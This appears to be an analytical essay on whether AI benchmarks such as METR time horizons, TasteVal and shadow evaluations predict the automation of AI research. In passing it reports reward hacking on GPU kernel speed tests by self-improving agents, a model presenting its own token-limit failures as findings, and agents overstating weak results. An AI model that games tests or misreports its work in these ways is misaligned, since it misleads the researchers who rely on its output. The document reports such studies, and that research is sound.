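METR's result depends on how much improvement a point represents at different parts of the scale. By dprkay's figures, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, AECI previously rose by about 15 points a year. If a point near the top of the scale represents half as much improvement as one lower down, there was no acceleration. If it represents twice as much, progress became almost four times as fast. METR's confidence interval doesn't account for either possibility, because METR took the scale as given when calculating it.

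The choice of scale can greatly change how fast progress appears. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, a small gain compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. But between the same two Opus models, the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a larger increase than all earlier models had made together. Lewis regards the charts of these two measures as essentially the same chart with different vertical axes, and sees no way to tell which axis is right.

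The index is still useful for studying speed, because we can time two developers over the same range of scores, and then the size of the units doesn't matter. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI took almost eight months to get from 143 (o1) to 150 (GPT-5), and Anthropic later took six months to cover nearly the same distance, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. But this comparison favors Anthropic because it came second, and it is easier to reach a level that a competitor has already shown to be possible.

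Another option is to measure progress in a unit that does not depend on the tests. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, used "effective compute". Its growth from an old model to a new one is how many times more computing power the old model's developers would have needed to match the new one with the algorithms of their day, given about three months to adapt. If the new model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. A fourfold increase means the same thing in any year, although it may not bring the same gain in useful ability.

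Nobody trains the hypothetical larger model, so researchers have to estimate the factor from smaller experiments. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would supply much of what the calculation needs. METR saw them, but they are among the redacted evidence.

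## Whether benchmark scores carry over to real research work

Time horizons and capability indexes are based mostly on well-specified tasks, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covers only tasks of that kind. Much of the work at an AI company is messier, and weeks may pass before anyone knows whether a decision was right. Benchmark results can help predict research automation only if they also hold for such work.

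Until recently, the best evidence came from small experiments with models that are now old. In 2026, AI companies began to publish how often agents finish the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them.

### Messier tasks and stricter marking

METR first looked for a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work in its original time-horizon paper, in early 2025. It scored its longer tasks for messiness by counting how many of 16 features each one had, such as mistakes that could be irreversible or a situation that changes while the agent is working. For each extra feature, models' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. If two tasks each take a person four hours but one has three more of these features, models would pass the messier one about 24 percentage points less often.

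The tasks had about three messiness features on average, and none had more than eight. METR guessed that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. If the same pattern continued, going from three features to nine would lower the success rate by nearly 50 percentage points, but METR had no tasks that messy to check. Models improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks in the suite, so messiness seemed to lower success rates without slowing improvement.

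A follow-up in August 2025 changed how the work was marked. METR gave 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR then scored the work holistically, judging whether it was good enough to use. None of the code it reviewed was ready to merge into the project. Common faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. Even code that passed every test needed 20 to 30 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole job. The agent may still have saved time on those jobs, although someone had to find the faults before repairing them.

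The largest study of this kind, published by METR in March 2026, concerns SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source software and automated tests check the result. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for strict or inconsistent reviewing, because the maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, so a current agent would probably do better.

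AI research may not need the same standard. Researchers throw away much of their experimental code, so untidiness matters less than in a public project. But silent bugs matter more, because they can lead a team to the wrong conclusion, and passing tests is weak evidence that there are none.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's report of November 18, 2026 has more direct evidence, from tasks that its researchers gave to agents in the course of their work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents finished without human intervention:

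| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied between kinds of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A person may spend hours monitoring a run, but much of that time is probably waiting. Inference code has to be correct and very fast, and OpenAI's engineers have presumably already made the easy improvements.

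OpenAI used an AI agent to sort these tasks by outcome instead of marking the results by hand. Its earlier post, from September, describes the agent as an "agentic classifier" that looked for tasks with a "ground truth" outcome. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The length of each task is an estimate of how long a person would take, as nobody timed people doing the tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that a model made similar estimates for a June report on users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The November figures come from an updated method, so they aren't an exact continuation of the September ones.

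These estimates could easily be wrong by more than a factor of four, as one in five of the expert estimates for METR's carefully written tasks was. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes also probably tilts the sample towards better-specified work. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a crash, the next run shows whether the fix worked, but there may be no clear outcome to record if the researcher asks why a new model learns more slowly than the old one.

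OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, which could also explain part of the rise since March. Suppose half of all delegated tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, with the success rates above. Agents would succeed 52% of the time overall. If researchers then learned what agents were good at and made monitoring 70% of what they delegated, the overall rate would rise to about 63%, even though the agents were no better. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

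Requiring that nobody steps in is a strict condition. In roughly the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at 35% of these tasks without help and at over 70% when successes with help are included. Because OpenAI's definition of an "automated research intern" allows for human direction, it could announce in September that it had built one, able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

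Anthropic has published a similar figure that measures something different. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so Claude could lead a task that OpenAI would not count as a success because someone had to correct the agent once. Anthropic's figure is also a share of the work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's is agents' success rate on the tasks people delegate to them. Claude itself produced some of Anthropic's ratings.

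In some places, agents have already replaced help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

### A 33-fold gap?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that such data contradict forecasts based on time horizons. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The Google data accompany its October 2026 model, Gemini 4 Argon.

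Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with the best models available on September 1, for which benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The smaller ratios match each company's data to the right models. If Naam calculated them from the same internal horizons, the benchmark horizon for those models is between 6 and 7 hours.

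A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports the 12 minutes. Treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through both. The log-odds of success in October are:

ln(0.46 / 0.54) ≈ −0.16 and ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ −0.62

The second task is twice as long as the first, so the log-odds fall by 0.46 each time a task gets twice as long. Following the curve back to shorter tasks gives both horizons, and the same steps work for March:

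| Horizon implied by OpenAI's two success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's reading of the data therefore seems about right, although two rounded percentages can't determine the 80% horizon precisely. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts predicted. These rough figures support that claim at 80% success, where the horizon barely changed in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Horizons on METR's newer tasks have reportedly doubled every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon on real work is therefore still growing more slowly, but the gap is much smaller than Naam's charts suggest.

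The 80% horizon is a poor basis for this comparison because a few tasks that no agent could finish can lower it a lot. A researcher may ask for a dataset that doesn't exist or for a result that isn't true. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible for the model in the earlier example, which had a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls to about 20 minutes, a fifth of what it was, while its 50% horizon falls only to 5.3 hours. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but no one does this for a researcher's requests.

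The benchmark side of the ratio is no more certain. Its figure of 6 to 7 hours is an estimate, because Naam infers each model's METR horizon from its ECI score. The 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold if Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, and would grow to 66-fold if the rival estimate is correct and they should be twice as long.

Comparing success rates within the bands that OpenAI measured is safer, because it doesn't depend on guessing what happens at 80% success. Faisal's second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra was a 50% horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, such a model would pass 91% of tasks in the shorter band and 85% in the longer one. OpenAI's agents fell far short of that, passing 46% and 35%.

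But METR's hours are those of contractors new to the code, and the engineers who maintained METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster. If the estimated human times at OpenAI refer to researchers who know the code, a three-hour task there would take one of METR's contractors 15 to 50 hours. This changes the prediction a great deal:

| Estimated human time | Success at OpenAI in October | Predicted, if the estimate means a newcomer's time | Predicted, if it means an insider's time |
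|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 91% | 45–71% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 85% | 31–57% |

Familiarity with the code could therefore account for most or even all of the shortfall. This assumes a lot, because OpenAI's classifier may not have based its estimates on any particular person, and the range of 5 to 18 comes from one organisation's code. Even so, the comparison suggests that someone using a time horizon to predict research automation should first convert it into the time of the company's own researchers. On METR's ratios, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between 2 and 8 hours of their time.

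The two measures also define success differently, and the differences don't all shift the results in the same direction. A benchmark agent gets complete instructions and works until it finishes or runs out of budget. A researcher may write two lines of instructions, expecting to add more later, and any correction then counts against the agent. But METR's tasks have automatic checks that an agent might pass with work no colleague would accept, whereas researchers at OpenAI have to use the agent's output.

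Delegation makes Naam's gap look smaller than it is. Researchers mostly delegate tasks they think an agent has some chance of finishing. If they gave agents a random sample of their work, the success rate would probably be lower than 46%.

The figure of 33 deserves little weight, because reasonable changes to either side of the comparison can move it by a factor of ten. Naam argues more convincingly that benchmarks lean towards clear-cut work because a machine can mark it. Naam also asks Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would help show whether the shortfall is similar at another company whose researchers rely heavily on agents.

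### Work that Epoch AI's staff would accept

OpenAI got its figures by using a classifier to assess what happened. Epoch AI instead gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it uses for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

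Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or asked for revisions on every task if an employee had submitted it.

When GPT-6 Astra attempted a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A simple automatic check might well have passed the experiment because it ran and produced numbers, but the result would have misled a forecaster who used it.

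A model that meets 65% of the requirements may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues note, it may be meeting the easier ones. The models could generate promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. And if work is acceptable only when it meets every requirement, the share of acceptable work could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It would meet all ten in only 0.65^10 ≈ 1.3% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time.

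Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, so Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the evaluation and now partly automates it in daily work. Removing the task makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average score then leaves out a success. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay flat even while models improve a lot.

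A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI. AI had produced proofs of famous open problems in mathematics that year, but a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's tasks include judgments of style and relevance that cannot be checked this way.

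The trial is small, and some of the work has little to do with building AI. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic where a human designer made a clean one, but an AI company could automate most of its research without good graphic design. The pilot experiment is much more relevant. It would be useful to know how often employees meet every requirement on their first attempt, since maintainers of projects in SWE-bench rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

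AI work that falls short can still save people time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, though the task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, was well specified.

### Agents that improve their own code

Skill on one benchmark may not carry over even to another benchmark. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, using an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. This is a demanding test because repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring scaffold can easily produce one that works only on the benchmark used to select it.

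The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed dollar budget, guided by a score it can see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code, called the scaffold, and the system tests the new version on the same set of tasks. It keeps a rewrite only if the new version gets a better average on held-out data that the research agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 proposes the rewrites, and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash does the research tasks. Both models stay the same throughout, so any gain has to come from the scaffold.

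Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the main run may have been lucky.

Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

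| Benchmark | Work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming-contest optimisation problems | 10 |
| MLE-bench | Kaggle competitions | 22 |
| FML-Bench | Machine-learning research code | 18 |
| WeatherBench 2 | A physics-based weather forecasting model | 1 |

The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. The weather task is the most interesting because the selection set had nothing like it. Both improved agents that Srikanth and colleagues tested found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while the original and human-built agents each found something comparable in at most one. However, a version from halfway through the run did better than the final one on MLE-bench and weather forecasting, so a higher grade on the selection tasks did not always mean better performance elsewhere.

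This is good evidence that skill at improving a given score is fairly general, but much weaker evidence about the rest of research, because all four benchmarks provide a goal and a number to improve. Even when the task is to improve a score, it matters how optimised the starting code is. METR warned in July that agents may find good solutions to "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading AI companies use.

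The study also measured reward hacking on kernels, the small programs that run basic calculations on a graphics processor. An agent can make a kernel look faster by exploiting the way the test measures speed, but the gain disappears in a real training run. The rate of reward hacking on these tasks fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% as the system improved, below the human-built agent's 39%, although the selection process didn't directly reward honesty. The held-out grading may have helped, since tricks that only raise the visible score aren't kept in the next version. At 32%, an engineer would still have to check every reported speed-up before using the kernel to train a model.

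## Tests of research judgment

Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is skill in choosing which questions, experiments or results deserve attention. It matters more as agents take over the coding, because a team that can build any experiment quickly still has to decide which ones should use its computing power. On one test of this skill, the best model already beats human experts, but on others models produce work that experts reject.

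Test designers need a way to score answers. They might score a program by its running time, but a choice of research direction has no such quick measure. For that, they usually rely on expert opinion, though experts disagree.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured how often reviewers disagree by sending the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. The committees mostly agreed on which papers to reject, but a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

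The acceptance of an AI-written paper is weak evidence of research skill, because poor papers sometimes get in and a developer can submit many. If a poor paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not mention the rejections.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases on which experts do agree. AI safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the raters were strongly confident in their preference. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with its labels only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable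 5 might be no better than guessing, or it might be close to the human rate. Keeping only the confident ratings also removes the close calls, where good judgment may matter most.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) evaluates models by running the experiments they propose and measuring the results, rather than relying on expert opinion. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and covers the last two.

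It has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, modelling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tasks are secret, so models can't have learned the solutions. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The model then proposes the next experiment. The model can see its score on one dataset, but its final result comes from another that it never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall.

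Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences between models should mostly reflect their choice of experiments. Working through the agent doesn't seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 performed about as well that way as when it did both jobs itself.

The human baseline comes from 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They had the same coding agent and the same budgets, but no AI help designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. But each model's result is an average over six runs per task, so the comparison favours the humans.

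The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passes after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn compare models far from human level with a model closer in ability and convert the result. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning an expert would have needed about three hours to match its final score.

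Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It declined one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out entirely barely changes the figure. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

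### Reaching the same score sooner

In the same runs, the quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1, models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of speeding up. That is about 1.8-fold growth per year, compared with 16-fold for the compute multiplier at its recent rate.

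Both trends can be right because late hours in a run bring small gains. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the hours double, reaching 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that stays 0.1 ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its compute multiplier is 2. But its score after 40 hours is 1.1, only 10% better than the expert's.

The multiplier is the more useful figure for forecasters who think computing power limits AI research, because it expresses the benefit of better choices as GPU hours saved. A multiplier of 2.3 does not mean "more than twice as good at research". TasteVal also allows only one experiment at a time. A company with a large cluster runs many at once, so it has fewer chances to learn from one result before choosing the next, and the multiplier there could be quite different.

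Part of the improvement seems to come from persistence. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 GPU hours in only 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models often only adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

Models were still worse than the experts at telling whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and GPT-5 had a similar weakness in METR's NanoGPT experiment. A model can therefore save a lot of computing power overall and still be poor at interpreting results, one of the skills TasteVal is supposed to measure.

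Models are also improving slowly at predicting experiment results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, with the earlier results from each run, and had them predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random noise allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Someone who can predict a result doesn't need to use GPU hours on the experiment, so faster progress at prediction would probably raise the compute multiplier too.

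Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5 to sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found no new technique in any of them. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a known method in some way. Forty GPU hours on a set problem may be a poor setting for invention, so this result is weak evidence about whether models are less inventive than people.

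### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 and found strong engineering but weak judgment. The model completed some software tasks that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

The November results by Kinniment and colleagues include tests meant to measure judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of them useful.

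That verdict is second-hand, and because "useful" is a single cut-off, it would be the same whether the best design needed an afternoon's editing or made no sense. METR's staff also design evaluations for a living, so they may have little use for a competent but ordinary idea. A fair human baseline would be designs by researchers outside METR, graded without the names attached.

In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a benchmark of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built LMCA to test whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones on questions whose answers remain in dispute. Anthropic calls this skill conceptual reasoning and considers it important for reducing risks from AI, where evidence is often limited.

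A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and those of experts. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has 2,140 expert ratings of 1,461 arguments, so more than half of the arguments must have been rated by only one expert. If experts disagree about arguments as much as they do about papers, even an excellent judge would score well below a perfect correlation. Comparing the score with human performance is more informative than the score alone.

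*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) examines more closely what goes wrong when an agent designs an evaluation. In its AutoBenchmark experiment, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to build a benchmark for AI research agents and revise it over ten rounds. After each round, AI models attempted the tasks, and Muse Spark could use their scores to make the next version harder.

An agent could make a benchmark hard by making it impossible, so it had to supply a reference solution that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and an AI judge checked each version for validity, correctness and usefulness. The judge flagged mistakes that a careful researcher would avoid. One draft had the answers in the evidence files. Another used well-known bugs that the models had probably memorised. In a third case, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved the homepage of a school of public health instead.

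Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, leaving almost no room to measure better models. Li and colleagues then gave the agent different amounts of help with two other benchmarks. One tested whether a model could judge if authors had answered a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from a one-sentence description of the goal, and 65.9 on the version it built with detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. The detailed instructions helped less on the other benchmark, which tested whether a model could avoid research ideas that had already failed, lowering the score from 90.7 to 84.4.

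The comparison with the unaided agent is weak because it rests on a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. The comparison between short and detailed instructions is better, and it suggests that people contributed more by specifying how to build the benchmark than by choosing what it should measure. If so, a company could not just pick the topic and leave the rest of such a project to this agent. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

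### Two complete research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested judgment over a whole project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had it write a paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs, and full internet access. It couldn't look up the answers because the submissions weren't public. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would, a method that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

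The agent did all the engineering without human help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. It proposed directions close to the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets it had picked by hand or generated, got negative results, and presented these as findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

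The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and its own reviews never recommended acceptance. These reviews pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing results instead of running better experiments, although it finished each project with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same problems, so the original scaffold was probably not the main cause. More seriously, nobody gave human researchers the same six days. The authors had spent months on their questions, and a good researcher might also fail to produce a publishable paper in a week, although one with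 half the budget left would probably have run a larger experiment.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Both studies tested Opus 4.8. In TasteVal, its compute multiplier was 0.84, close to the best human attempts, but in the shadow evaluations it wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected. Since the model was the same, the difference in results must come largely from the tasks and the standard of comparison.

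In TasteVal, somebody has already decided what counts as success, and scoring typically takes under ten minutes. A model that runs a bad experiment sees a bad score and can try something else. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide for itself what evidence would answer the question. When it tested an idea on a dataset that was too small, it had no score to alert it to the mistake. METR's evaluation-design task has the same difficulty, because a model can't check whether METR's researchers will find its design useful.

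Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation. For four of the tasks, they hid the score and the data used to calculate it, so models had to work out their own measure of progress. The compute multipliers fell by roughly half:

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the score, so models would probably compare better with experts who couldn't see it. Without the score, Opus 5 built test sets from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden data to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

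A hidden score therefore seems to explain only part of the conflict. The models still had a well-chosen problem and knew that a numerical answer existed. In an open research project, they also have to judge whether a question is worth the effort and when they have answered it.

Choosing the question may not be the hardest part of research for models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse when it compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published later. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

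The scoring may explain part of this disagreement. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely proposals matched what researchers went on to do, so a good approach that nobody tried would count as a miss. But their result fits the shadow evaluations, where the agent chose sensible directions and then tested them badly. Another possible reason for the disagreement is that Hall and Myers studied political economy, where good study design may depend on different skills. Forecasters have reason to be wary of assuming that humans will keep choosing the questions while AI does everything else.

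### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations. If they are right, automatically scored benchmarks will become steadily worse at predicting research automation, because scores will rise faster than AI's ability to do the open-ended parts of research.

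A good reason to expect this is that companies can train models directly on tasks that a program can score. TasteVal's compute multiplier and the horizons on METR's newer tasks have both reportedly been doubling in under four months. There was no automatic check for the work that experts rejected in the shadow evaluations or for METR's evaluation-design task.

But those rejections show only that a gap exists, not that it is growing. Testing for growth would require giving the same open-ended tasks to successive models and comparing the trends. The shadow evaluations used two models from the same period, and AutoBenchmark used one agent. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more creative evaluations were welcome but much more work was needed.

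The hidden-score experiment is one of the few that allow a comparison over time, but whether the gap between the visible-score and hidden-score multipliers is growing depends on how one measures it. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the difference grew from about 0.08 to 0.58, while the proportional loss shrank slightly, from 60% to 51%. The loss can also be expressed as time. If the multiplier doubles every 3 months, losing half of it puts a model about 3 months behind where it would be with a visible score. If that delay stayed constant, the difference between the multipliers would keep growing even though models were falling no further behind.

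Two models and four tasks are too few to settle the question, and hiding the score makes a task only mildly open-ended. Agents at OpenAI also got better at delegated tasks between March and October, so progress isn't limited to benchmarks, but those figures cover only tasks with a clear outcome.

Models' judgment could be improving even if their papers keep getting rejected, because one bad decision can be enough to get a paper rejected. The detailed grades and logs would show progress sooner than the accept-or-reject decision. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If newer models still abandon their best ideas within hours and leave half the budget unspent, while their TasteVal scores keep doubling, there will be much stronger evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and performance on research projects is growing.

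## From completed tasks to faster research

A model can take over many research tasks and still speed up research only a little, because the work it doesn't do takes as long as before. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI makes 60% of that work ten times faster. That part shrinks from 24 hours to 2.4, but the other 16 hours remain, so the week's work now takes 18.4 hours. The researcher is 40 / 18.4 ≈ 2.2 times as fast.

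The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. With f = 0.6 and s = 10, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2. If AI did the same 60% instantly, the speedup would rise only to 2.5. If AI instead made the work that fills 80% of working time ten times faster, the speedup would be 3.6. Once AI is good at one kind of work, helping with another kind speeds up research more than getting even better at the first.

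### From a success rate to hours saved

A benchmark's success rate is not the s in this formula. Somebody has to write the instructions, check the result and deal with failures. Suppose that instructing and checking take a fifth of the time the task would take by hand, and that the person redoes every failed task from scratch. If such tasks make up 60% of the job, the speed-ups are:

| Agent's success rate | Speed-up on delegated tasks | Speed-up on the whole job |
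|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none |
| 46% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5 times | 1.9 times |

In October, OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Delegating would slow the person down if the success rate were below 20%. The table underestimates the time saved by people who can repair a failed attempt or do something else while the agent works, but overestimates it if they miss errors.

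Checking agents' work can also become the bottleneck as they write more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted the code changes each one completed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use, but the company reached its target only in the tenth month. Counting changes is a crude measure of output, and the developers weren't doing AI research. Still, the delay is a reason not to expect the full benefit of a new model in the month it comes out.

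### Computing power as a second input

Researchers who work much faster still have to wait for experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named how long experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

A simple model treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important:

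progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If labour becomes four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress is 4^0.5 = 2 times as fast. If all researchers became 2.2 times as fast, like the one in the first example, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

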